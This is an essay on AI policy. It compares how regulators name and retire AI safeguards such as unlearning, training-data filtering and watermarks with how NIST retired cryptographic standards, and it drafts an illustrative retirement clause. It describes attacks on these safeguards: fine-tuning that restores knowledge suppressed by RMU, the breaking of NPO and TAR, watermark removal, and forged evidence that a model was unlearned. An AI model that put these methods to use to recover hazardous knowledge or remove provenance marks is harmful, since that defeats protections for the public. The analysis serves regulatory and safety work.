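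Some large developers have said they filter dangerous content out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of them had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters resemble the ones in the experiments.

Researchers have also tested only a narrow range of models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* handled only text and had not been trained as assistants. A model that reasons at length before answering might reconstruct facts that a smaller one could not, and a model that reads images might learn from diagrams that a text filter ignores.

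A regulator could ask a developer to train small filtered and unfiltered models on the same data as the full-sized one. The Deep Ignorance project did this for under half a million dollars. The regulator would then have to assume the result holds for the full-sized model. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew almost sevenfold between the smallest model and the largest, so a test on the smallest would have underestimated the advantage in the largest.

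## AI rules that name techniques, and how they can be revised

No AI rule in force in the EU or the United States appears to require a particular method of unlearning or of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. But several rules name techniques in weaker ways, and some of these rules could still protect a developer whose technique has failed.

A rule can require a technique, so a developer who uses anything else breaks the rule. It can list the technique as an example of how to meet a broader duty. Or it can accept the technique as evidence of compliance, so a developer who chooses something else has to prove that the alternative works. If a technique on a list of examples fails, the broader duty still applies and the developer has to find something better. A technique accepted as evidence causes more trouble if it fails, because developers can keep relying on it until someone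 formally withdraws the acceptance.

China comes closest to mandating filtering. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which tells providers to filter all their training data for illegal and harmful content. The committee lists keywords, classifiers and manual sampling as methods but lets providers use others.

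### The safeguards in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, but lets them choose the safeguards. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code for the European Commission, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that fills in the details. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers systemic risks.

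Measure 5.1 of the chapter gives eight examples of safeguards, including screening a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests, and initially limiting access to vetted users. "Filtering and cleaning training data" comes first, but its example concerns data that could teach a model bad habits, such as misleading accounts of its own reasoning, rather than texts about pathogens. Unlearning isn't listed, but a developer could present it as one of the "other emerging safety mitigations" in the last item.

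A signatory doesn't have to use any of the eight. Its safeguards have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against deliberate attacks. Samwald and colleagues give fine-tuning as an example. Developers must also take into account how they release the model. RMU could hardly meet this standard as the main safeguard of a dangerous open-weight model, since fine-tuning it on ten harmless texts undoes it. It might meet the standard as one of several layers on a company's own servers, which is how its developers recommended using it.

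The glossary defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at the time. The state of the art goes further, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. A method can therefore stop being appropriate as knowledge advances, without anyone amending the Code. Best practice is the weak point, because developers could keep accepting a method after outsiders had broken it. Samwald and colleagues partly close this gap with a recital in which signatories recognise that they will often need at least the state of the art.

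The chapter also requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques when they test their safeguards, to include attacks such as fine-tuning, and to consider whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguard. When they measure what a model can do, they must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. A developer who tested a model after unlearning only by asking it the WMDP questions would not meet this standard.

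The rules on protecting model weights from theft come closer to mandating techniques. An appendix pairs each objective with named measures. To protect stored weights, for example, developers should use encryption with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a particular kind of security chip. A developer can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. If someone broke a named measure, a developer could replace it without waiting for a new edition of the Code.

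### When research undermines a safeguard

Suppose a signatory offers a model through an interface and relies on unlearning to keep customers from learning about pathogens. A university group then shows that customers can restore the model's knowledge by fine-tuning it through the interface.

Before release, the developer had to give the AI Office a Model Report that justified the remaining risk and listed the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Recovery of filtered or unlearned knowledge through fine-tuning belongs on that list, and a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of large AI developers, describes the effectiveness of filtering and unlearning as an open research question. It warns that users can circumvent both by supplying the missing knowledge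 through fine-tuning or at the time of use.

The developer must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and must restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. The Code also requires reviews at regular intervals, so a developer can't avoid every review by disputing the evidence.

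| What has to be reviewed | Who reviews it | Regular interval | What can bring the review forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The developer | Six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Evidence that undermines the case for accepting the risk |
| The developer's overall safety framework | The developer | 12 months | For example, a safeguard that has become materially less effective |
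| The Code | The AI Office | At least every two years | New technology, changed risks or experience with the law |

In the first two rows, the developer decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it may have a commercial reason to find that it isn't. Its only deadline for finishing an updated report is "within a reasonable amount of time". Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the developer's duties with fines. But the Code contains no measure of failure, such as a recovery share, that the developer and the Commission could use to settle a dispute.

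The Code does make failures easier to find. Signatories normally have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These requirements reduce the advantage a secret method has over a published one, although developers choose the evaluators under criteria they write themselves.

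A developer can skip some of this work for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model" it has already assessed. If the reference model loses that status, perhaps because someone has broken its safeguard, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. This is one of the few fixed transition periods in the chapter. RMU, NPO and TAR each lasted less than six months before someone published a failure.

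None of these steps can recall an open-weight model. The useful provision for such models is an earlier one, which requires the developer, when deciding whether to release, to leave a safety margin for the chance that someone will circumvent the safeguards. After the results on RMU, developers should assume that this chance is high for any unlearning method that only its inventors have tested.

The chapter also excludes many models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, training each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than 1/400 of the threshold. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. A smaller developer could therefore publish a model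 with a broken safeguard and have no duty under the chapter to reassess it.

### Revising the Code

The drafters wanted a revision procedure in place from the start. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing the Code, according to its introduction. The final chapter has no such appendix. The drafters instead set out their recommendations in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They called for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. Between reviews, they wanted the AI Office to issue guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

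The European Commission has accepted the two-year interval and says that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process for updates. The first review is due by the summer of 2027. Two years is much shorter than NIST's five-year interval, but RMU went only four months without a published failure. The interval matters less than it would if the techniques were mandatory, because developers must have robust safeguards regardless of which examples are listed.

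A revised Code also won't bind anyone automatically. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new text, and they can leave the Code at any time. A company that left would still have to comply with the AI Act and demonstrate its compliance by other means. The same would presumably apply to a company that kept to an outdated version, but the Commission would have to decide how much weight to give the old signature.

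On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in the Act, so following it can serve as evidence of compliance, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission can reassess that opinion. Samwald and colleagues state at the start of their chapter of the Code that following the Code is not conclusive evidence. A signatory whose data filtering has failed therefore can't win a dispute just by showing that Measure 5.1 lists it.

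According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the AI Act allows the Commission to approve the Code by an implementing act, a binding decision that national governments vote on, and give it "general validity" across the EU. Developers would gain certainty, but each later change might then need another implementing act, so the Code would probably be slower to correct. The Act's *Article 56* requires the AI Office to encourage the review of codes "as appropriate", but sets no deadline.

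The Commission can also change some parts of the Act without new legislation, including the computing threshold and the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year (European Commission, 2025). This resembles NIST's practice of keeping changeable details out of statute. However, these powers let the Commission change which systems the rules cover, and they don't create a list of approved safeguards.

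### Harmonised standards and formal objections

Developers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. This is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. No such standard for general-purpose models seems to exist yet.

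If one did, and it named an unlearning method, the method would have much stronger protection than the Code could give it. A developer could answer a critical paper by pointing to the presumption, and an authority would have to build a separate case against each model. The Commission would have to remove the reference from the Official Journal to end the presumption for everyone.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which is still in force, sets out the procedure. Under Article 11, *Formal objections to harmonised standards*, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard doesn't fully meet the requirements it is meant to cover, and must send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission notifies interested parties, consults a committee or other experts in the field, and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the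 standard. It can also ask the standards body to revise the text. The EU's 2009 rules on toys, in a chapter headed *Conformity of Toys*, gave the Commission the same choices.

Researchers who show that a named technique fails can't use this procedure themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object. NIST takes comments from anyone, although it ignored good ones about Dual_EC_DRBG for years.

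The option to restrict a reference would suit AI safeguards well. The Commission could keep the presumption for a method used behind an interface but end it for open-weight models, much as NIST banned SHA-1 for signatures but kept it for other purposes. If the Commission withdrew the reference altogether, developers could still use the method, but they would have to prove that their models met the law.

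Article 11 sets no deadline for deciding an objection. A government has to prepare its case, the Commission has to consult, and national representatives then vote on a withdrawal. Even an uncontested case is likely to take months, and developers keep the presumption in the meantime. The Commission publishes its decisions on its *Notification system* page, where developers can follow changes in one place.

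### Erasure requests and output filters

Data-protection authorities discuss unlearning more directly than AI regulators do, because the right to be forgotten can cover personal data that a model has memorised. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't name a method for erasing such data.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published recommendations on this problem in February 2025. It prefers retraining the model without the data, where that is possible and proportionate. Where it isn't, the CNIL accepts filters that stop the model from revealing the data, provided the company can show that they are effective and robust. The CNIL therefore sometimes accepts suppression instead of removal, to use the terms applied to dangerous knowledge. Filtering is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, where the person mainly needs the system to stop publishing their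 details, but it offers little protection if the company releases the weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, suggests several measures that could reduce risks to individuals in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. One is to let people report personal data that a model reproduces, so that the company can consider unlearning techniques. The Board does not require unlearning or treat its use as proof of erasure.

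If a filter or an unlearning method fails, the company still has a duty to the person whose data has reappeared, and an authority can order further measures without waiting for the guidance to be revised. The Board notes that in serious cases authorities may order a company to delete the training data or even the model. The Board considers a model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A new extraction attack could therefore bring a model back under the law without any change to the model or the rule.

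The weakness is that each case depends on someone noticing the problem. A person whose address a model has memorised may never learn that a published attack can extract it. An authority could withdraw a method for every company at once, but only if it maintained a list of accepted methods.

### What the law expects of unlearning

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that unlearning can't deliver much of what lawyers and policymakers expect from it. They distinguish between removing the influence of particular training data on a model and stopping the model from producing particular outputs. A company may achieve either without the other.

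A technique that only blocks a model's outputs leaves the training data's influence on the model in place, so it doesn't give people the erasure they have a legal right to. Removing the data may still not prevent the unwanted output, because the model can combine what it learnt elsewhere. For example, a model that has never seen a picture of a cartoon character may still draw something very similar from a description.

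Cooper and colleagues add that a model, its outputs, and what people do with those outputs are three different things. A chemistry explanation may help a student or a poisoner, and nothing in the training data determines which, so no change to the weights can guarantee lawful use of the answers. Cooper and colleagues still consider unlearning one useful tool among several, and they advise policymakers to treat it as a best effort rather than a guarantee.

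Later work has mostly strengthened their case. For example, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed separating untraining from unlearning, and O'Brien and colleagues ran tests with facts supplied in the prompt. But the filtering experiments also gave regulators a way to measure how hard it is to restore knowledge that a developer has kept out of a model, and they can write a rule based on that measurement. The measurement does not guarantee how people will use the model.

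A rule that mandates a technique also has to state what the technique is meant to achieve. Otherwise, a regulator can't tell whether it has failed, since the same technique may achieve the goal of a privacy rule but not that of a weapons rule.

### Watermarks and the marking code

EU rules on marking AI-generated content come closer to requiring named techniques. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. A recital lists possible methods, including watermarks (patterns hidden in the content) and metadata (information attached to the file).

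The Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code on marking in December 2025 and planned to finish it by mid-2026. The experts who wrote the draft concluded that no single technique was enough, so they proposed that signatories combine digitally signed metadata with a watermark that people can't perceive, and add other records where necessary. Their proposal is more specific than Measure 5.1 because signatories would have to use both kinds of technique, although they could choose their own watermark.

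Combining metadata with a watermark provides some protection if one of them fails. Metadata often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads a file, while a watermark may survive. If someone learns to remove one company's watermark, the company can switch to another for new content, but images it has already published keep the old mark.

A failure of watermarking in general would be harder to deal with. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the content. The attacker must be able to make small random changes and check that the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats both steps until the watermark is gone. If those assumptions hold in practice, no replacement watermark could resist a determined attacker.

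The AI Act allows for this by requiring marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the state of the art. A provider wouldn't break the law just because a perfect watermark is impossible. But a provider could use the same wording to justify keeping a weak method, by claiming that nothing better was feasible. The signatories' duty to combine techniques would also remain until someone revised the code, even if one technique had become nearly useless. Keeping the duty might still be sensible, since a mark that a determined forger can remove may identify most of the content that ordinary users share.

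### State laws with an updating mechanism

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year, but the Act doesn't prescribe safeguards. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology has to review the law's scope each year and recommend whether to update its definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model. The legislature then has to act on the recommendations.

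Another California law of 2025, AB 853, allows its content-marking rules to change faster. From 2027, large online platforms must detect information about a file's origin if it follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. When the body updates its specification and the industry adopts the new version, the platforms' duty changes without new legislation. The legislature avoided naming a technique that could become obsolete, but it also gave up control over how quickly a broken specification is retired. If the industry keeps using a specification after researchers have shown how to forge its records, platforms will still have to detect those records.

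## What carries over from cryptography to AI safeguards, and what does not

NIST has retired, or set dates for retiring, all four cryptographic techniques described above. No regulator seems to have retired an AI safeguard. The table compares the four techniques with RMU (an unlearning method) and document filtering.

| Case | First public warning | Demonstrated failure | First official action | End of permitted use | Successor |
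|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | October 1975 | July 1998 | October 1999 | May 2007 | Triple DES, then AES from 2001 |
| SHA-1, new signatures | February 2005 | February 2017 | March 2006 | End of 2013, with exceptions | SHA-2, since 2002 |
| SHA-1, other uses | None specific to them | None | December 2022 | End of 2030 | SHA-2 and SHA-3 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | August 2007 | None in public | September 2013 | June 2015 | Three generators in the same standard |
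| RSA and elliptic curves | 1994 | None | October 2026 | End of 2035 | Three standards, since August 2024 |
| RMU | March 2024, from its developers | July 2024 | None | None set | None approved |
| Document filtering | August 2025, from its developers | Depends on the test | None | None set | Experimental methods only |

NIST took eight years and ten months to end the use of DES after EFF's search, and the same time to end new SHA-1 signatures after the theoretical attack of 2005. It ended those signatures more than three years before anyone published a collision. Dual_EC_DRBG stayed approved for almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. The last permitted use of RSA will come 41 years after Shor's algorithm.

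Unlearning methods have failed much sooner than cryptographic standards. The first published failure of RMU came four months after its publication, that of NPO after five months, and that of TAR after at most five. DES had been a standard for 21 and a half years before EFF's key search, and SHA-1 for about ten before the first serious attack. If a regulator had required RMU and then retired it at the pace of DES, developers would have had to use it until May 2033.

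This comparison is a little unfair to unlearning. NBS had DES evaluated before any agency had to use it, while RMU was a new research proposal, more like one of the 82 entries in NIST's post-quantum competition than the three standards that came out of it. The AES candidates faced almost three and a half years of public attack before NIST approved one. RMU, NPO and TAR would probably have dropped out of such a competition in its first year. A regulator could require a similar period of public testing before mandating a technique, but if it also copied NIST's long phase-outs, a broken AI safeguard would stay in force for many times as long as it had seemed to work.

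### Lost strength and structural flaws

DES lost strength gradually because searching its keys kept getting cheaper, while its design stayed sound. Hellman's 1975 machine would have tested 50,000 keys a second per dollar. Wiener's 1994 design would have tested about 2.9 million, or 57 times as many. That increase is equivalent to removing a little under six bits from the key, so DES lost about one bit every three and a quarter years. At that rate, the eight extra bits that Diffie and Hellman wanted would have delayed the danger by about 26 years.

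Scheduled dates suit this kind of gradual decline because NIST can estimate it years ahead. A structural flaw, however, can be discovered without warning. SHA-1 was supposed to have 80 bits of collision resistance, but an attack announced in 2005 cut that to 69 at once. At the rate DES weakened, losing those 11 bits would have taken 36 years. A rule therefore also needs a trigger, meaning evidence that starts a retirement whenever it appears.

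Some cases involve both a structural flaw and engineering progress. Shor's algorithm exposes a structural flaw in RSA, but engineering progress determines when anyone can exploit it. Dual_EC_DRBG was weak from the start, and NIST acted when it lost confidence in the algorithm's source, so this case fits neither pattern well.

Filtering resembles DES in that an attacker has to pay for retraining, and the price should fall as chips improve. But regulators have little evidence of a steady decline they could plan around. O'Brien and colleagues warn that fine-tuning attacks are difficult to compare, and nobody seems to have tracked the same filtered model's resistance from year to year. The price is also already low. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used two processors for 17 hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour for each processor, whereas Hellman's machine for breaking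 DES would have cost $20 million. Cheaper chips hardly matter to an attacker who pays so little, and the main obstacle is finding suitable text. An AI model that could write the text might remove that obstacle suddenly, so filtering needs a trigger as well as a review date.

Suppression by unlearning fits the structural pattern better. Ten harmless texts restored most of what RMU had suppressed, without any advance in computing. However, cryptographers often get years of warning between a theoretical flaw and a practical attack. MD5, an older hash function, is an example, described in Harvard student Cakar's summary of a lecture by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Researchers found a weakness in one of its components in 1993 and a full collision in 2004. Many people dismissed the attacks as academic until 2012, when the Flame malware was found to have used a collision to forge a Microsoft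 certificate.

RMU's users had no such interval, because the early attacks were practical and needed few resources. Retirement triggered by a demonstrated failure comes too late for any model whose weights are already public.

Other methods share RMU's flaw. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, discussed TAR in a 2025 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. He said its developers had trained it against weak attacks, as the developers of early defences for image classifiers had done, and that stronger attacks broke both. A regulator that replaced RMU with another method from the same family could soon have the same problem. If it excluded the whole family instead, it would have to define the family narrowly to avoid also excluding the more robust suppression during pretraining that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

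### Carlini's comparison with cryptography

Carlini has compared machine learning with cryptography for years, mostly to machine learning's disadvantage. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) asked whether his field was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. He concluded that it was closer to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave the subject its mathematical theory in the 1940s. One of his reasons was a comparison he credits to the computer scientist David Evans.

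| Field | Attacker's chance of success against a good defence | Chance at which researchers call the defence broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| Computer systems | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$, or one half | $2^{0}$, or certainty |

Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if someone doubles an attacker's negligible chance of success. Carlini explained in the interview that they react this early because attacks only get better. Reacting this early let NIST start retiring SHA-1 signatures almost eleven years before the first public collision. An AI safeguard that already fails half the time leaves no comparable time to replace it before attacks succeed.

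Carlini also argued, on the other side, that AI researchers might arrive at a robust safeguard through repeated attacks and fixes, without being able to explain why it works. Nobody has a general proof that AES is secure. Cryptographers designed ciphers, attacked them and fixed the flaws for decades, and they trust AES because it has survived. He thinks this would be harder for AI researchers, because a cipher only has to resist attack while a model also has to be useful. He added that analogies between fields are always fraught.

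He was more definite about mandating specific techniques. He said he would be concerned if someone told developers they must use a particular defence against fine-tuning, "because the defense doesn't work".

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue in *Position* (2025) that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to language models. An attacker who can change a model's weights is strictly more powerful than one who can only choose its input. They acknowledge the opposing view that the work looks harder only because researchers have moved from simplified problems to real ones. They recommend working on narrow, well-defined problems to make scientific progress. A rule could apply the same advice by requiring a safeguard to withstand a stated amount of fine-tuning, instead of requiring it to make a model "safe".

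### Weights that nobody can recall

Published weights resemble the encrypted traffic that eavesdroppers store until they can read it. In both cases, retiring the technique protects only later models and messages. According to Cakar's notes, Barak contrasted leaked weights with bank fraud, since a bank can often detect and reverse a fraudulent payment.

Mosca's theorem, which NIST uses to time the move to post-quantum algorithms, shows where AI safeguards differ from cryptography. The theorem depends on $X$, the number of years the data must stay secret. For an agency's ten-year plan, $X$ is ten. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous has no obvious expiry date, so for an open-weight model $X$ may be unlimited. The regulator then has to ask before release whether the safeguard will ever fail, which is much harder to answer than whether it will last until 2035.

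In practice, an old model adds little to the danger once newer models or published papers offer the same knowledge just as easily. The failure of its safeguards then matters less, but only because the knowledge has already spread in other ways.

NIST's approach to old ciphertext is still useful for AI safeguards. Barker and Roginsky rely on telling the user that a file may no longer be confidential. A regulator could similarly tell companies that host open-weight models which of those models have a safeguard that no longer works.

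### No equivalent of bits of security

NIST measures the strength of very different algorithms in the same unit, bits. Barker and Roginsky describe security strength as an estimate of how hard it is to defeat the protection with ordinary computers, provided the key was generated correctly. An algorithm with $k$ bits of strength takes about $2^k$ operations to break. Because the unit is shared, NIST can set a single minimum strength for protecting federal data, currently 112 bits.

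Results on AI safeguards can also be expressed in bits, though the researchers don't do this. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering set their largest model back by a factor of 7,000 in compute on medical text, or about 13 bits ($\log_2 7000$). They also found filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, an advantage of about three bits. The 13 bits describe how little the model learnt in pretraining. The three-bit advantage is more relevant to an open-weight model, but it only compares filtering with another safeguard and doesn't measure the total effort an attack would take.

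Even a fixed test can mislead. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two Deep Ignorance models, one filtered and one unfiltered. The researchers rescaled some of the weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged, then fine-tuned each model for 293 steps. After rescaling, the filtered model ended 8.7 points higher on questions held out from the fine-tuning, so the filter looked weaker. With a different scale, the unfiltered model ended 17.3 points lower, so it looked better protected although nobody had removed anything from it. An attacker can use different settings from the tester's, so this apparent protection offers little security.

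The bits of security that cryptographers assign are also estimates, and the figure for SHA-1 has fallen over time. A regulator could use a cruder measure for AI safeguards, more like a crash test for one car, if it specified the test conditions and revised them as attacks improved.

Some researchers have tried to borrow a more exact measure from cryptography. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define unlearning as a game. An adversary receives either an unlearned model $M_u$ or a control $M_c$, retrained without the forget set, and has to tell which it is. Cryptographers usually score such a game by the adversary's advantage,

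$$\mathrm{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\mathcal{A}(M_u) = 1] - \Pr[\mathcal{A}(M_c) = 1]\big|$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ answers 1 if it thinks the model is the unlearned one. An advantage of zero means the adversary can only guess. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) proposes a similar score for a game in which the adversary has to tell forgotten data from test data.

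Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on a small image classifier, and the adversary could spot the unlearned model every time they changed the method. They show that one family of methods with mathematical privacy guarantees can pass this test only by making the model as useless as an untrained one. Their definition is precise, but it covers only untraining, which is the privacy goal, not the removal of dangerous knowledge. The test also needs a retrained control, which for a large language model costs about as much as the original training.

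### Checking a claimed failure

Anyone can download the two PDF files that Google and CWI published in 2017, hash them and see within seconds that the results match. The files are harmless, so publishing the proof put nobody at risk.

To check a claim that fine-tuning restores a model's knowledge, a regulator needs the same weights, texts, settings and questions, along with a control model. If the knowledge is dangerous, researchers can't safely publish the questions and answers. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

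The regulator only has to confirm that one attack succeeds to retire a technique, without settling that harder question. It could repeat even O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack in under a day. Cryptographic failures can also be hard to prove, as with the suspected trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

It may be harder to check that a developer used the required technique. Brimhall and colleagues cite research on forging evidence that a model never saw the forget set. By choosing the order of the remaining data, a developer can produce the same weights as training on all the data. An inspector therefore can't confirm from the weights alone that a developer filtered its data, and would need reliable training records.

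### Retiring a technique without a successor

NBS kept DES in 1987 partly because most agencies had nothing to replace it with. A regulator that had required RMU would have been in a similar position in late 2024, when researchers had broken NPO and TAR as well.

More candidates exist now, but none is a general replacement the way AES was for DES. Jin and colleagues report that REX matched the strongest of nine unlearning methods at removing hazardous knowledge, but it works only on mixture-of-experts models. Token filtering and suppression during pretraining require the developer to train a new model, so they can't repair an existing one.

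However, an AI regulator has an option that NBS lacked. A developer without a working safeguard can keep its model's weights private, whereas agencies in 1987 had to communicate even without a good cipher. Carlini, as a guest in Barak's course, similarly said that sometimes the best defence is not to do the thing that will cause problems. He noted that no hospital had leaked patient data through a published model because hospitals hadn't published such models.

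Keeping weights private also limits safety research, because outside groups can't test a private model as freely as they tested RMU. In the interview, Carlini said he would rather have models that are safe in general than models that are safe only because a company restricts access to them.

### Few outside testers

Cryptographers around the world attacked the AES candidates and have kept attacking AES for 25 years. AI safeguards get much less attention from researchers trying to break them. Carlini said in the interview that, as of about 2024, his papers had probably broken more defences for image classifiers than all other papers combined. These defences address one of the most studied problems in the field, with more than nine thousand papers by his count.

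Developers' own tests are a poor substitute for independent testing. Carlini's 2019 lecture covered 13 defences from a single conference the year before, most of which had come with a serious evaluation. He and his colleagues re-examined them and found seven broken. In his later talk, he described a defence from a leading security conference that appeared to classify every test image correctly under its developers' own attack. When he changed one character in the attack code, accuracy fell to 5%. The defence's developers, like most, had a financial or professional interest in success, but an honest mistake is enough to explain such a result.

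A few outside testers were still enough to expose flaws in RMU, NPO and TAR. The shortage of testers matters more when nobody has reported a failure. A new unlearning method may have no reported failures only because nobody has tried to break it, so a regulator needs to know who has attacked it, and with what budget, before treating the lack of reports as evidence in its favour.

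## A retirement clause for a named AI safeguard, worked through

A regulator that names a safeguard in a rule can include the terms for retiring it in the same rule. The clause below illustrates this for a hypothetical rule on unlearning. It uses NIST's statuses and the recovery share from the held-out-facts test, but an agency would have to justify its own numbers.

> *Illustrative clause*
>
> 1. A developer must make sure that nobody who obtains or uses its model can cheaply recover hazardous knowledge from it. Nothing below limits this duty.
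> 2. A developer may show compliance by using a technique on the Agency's list, which the Agency may amend. Each entry covers one version of a technique for one kind of release, either open weights or access through an interface.
> 3. The Agency may list a technique only after 12 months of public testing in which at least two independent teams have tried to defeat it and no recovery share has exceeded 25%.
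> 4. Anyone may report an attack that uses only the access the entry covers. If an independent laboratory repeats the attack within 60 days and finds a recovery share above 50%, the Agency must publish a notice of failure.
> 5. On the date of the notice, the Agency deprecates the technique, and a developer who still relies on it must publish a risk assessment. The Agency disallows the technique 180 days after the notice.
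> 6. An entry lapses after two years unless the Agency reaffirms it based on evidence from new attacks.
> 7. A developer who learns of an attack that might meet paragraph 4 must report it within 14 days.
> 8. If the list has no technique for a kind of release, a developer must prove by other evidence that it meets paragraph 1, or not make that kind of release.
> 9. The Agency may not penalise a developer for a release that complied on the day it took place, unless the developer had violated paragraph 7.

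### The duty, the list and the entry test

Paragraph 1 states the purpose separately from the list of techniques, so the duty remains when the agency removes a technique. If the rule had consisted only of "apply RMU", the agency could not have removed RMU without removing the whole requirement.

The clause is an example of what McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call planned adaptation. A government commits in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and makes an organised effort to collect the facts for it. They looked at 32 US initiatives for revising rules and found only five that did both. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried out the reviews. Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence. The highway safety agency published studies of its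 past rules, but its own staff could not remember anyone using them to adjust a rule.

Each entry covers a single version because researchers keep producing variants. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes two variants of RMU. Adaptive RMU scales the random target to the size of each text's original representation, and RSV adds noise to that representation instead of replacing it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a third, which disturbs selected features. If approval of RMU had extended to all of these, developers could have relied on versions that nobody had attacked. When one version fails, the agency should run the same attack on its listed variants, since a developer could otherwise switch to a near copy.

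The entry test resembles a "sunrise" clause, which brings a rule into effect only once certain conditions are met. Ranchordás, in *Innovation experimentalism in the age of the sharing economy*, recommends such clauses where regulators cannot yet make informed predictions about a product. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye 2016) outlines a more gradual model from medicine, called adaptive licensing. A regulator approves a drug early for a limited group of patients, on conditions, then monitors the results through registries and health records and adjusts the licence. An agency could similarly list an unlearning method first for models accessed through an interface, where a company can replace the method if it fails, and consider it for open-weight release only after it has a longer record.

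The list might well start empty, because even KUnBR, one of the more robust unlearning methods, exceeded the 25% limit on both Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The gap between that limit and the 50% trigger is deliberate, because with a single threshold, measurement error alone could make a technique near it gain and lose approval.

Someone also has to pay the testers who attack the safeguard. McCray and colleagues describe expert panels that used to review American nutrition standards about every five years. After their core funding ended in 1995, reviews took place only when organisers could assemble sponsors, and one on vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors. An agency could charge developers a listing fee and use it to hire testers, as long as the developers did not choose the testers.

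### The threshold and who applies it

Where it can, the laboratory should measure the recovery share against a control model instead of against guessing. If the control scores $c$ after the same fine-tuning, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are again the accuracies before unlearning and after the attack, then

$$R = \frac{a_1 - c}{a_0 - c}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% before unlearning and 69% after the attack. If the control scores 31%, $R$ is 78% and the technique fails, but if the control scores 60%, $R$ is 45% and the technique does not fail.

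Developers of large models rarely have a control. Without one, the agency can use the score from guessing as $c$, provided the attack involves no text on the subject. The ten harmless examples that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU meet this condition, and their result gives an $R$ of 93%.

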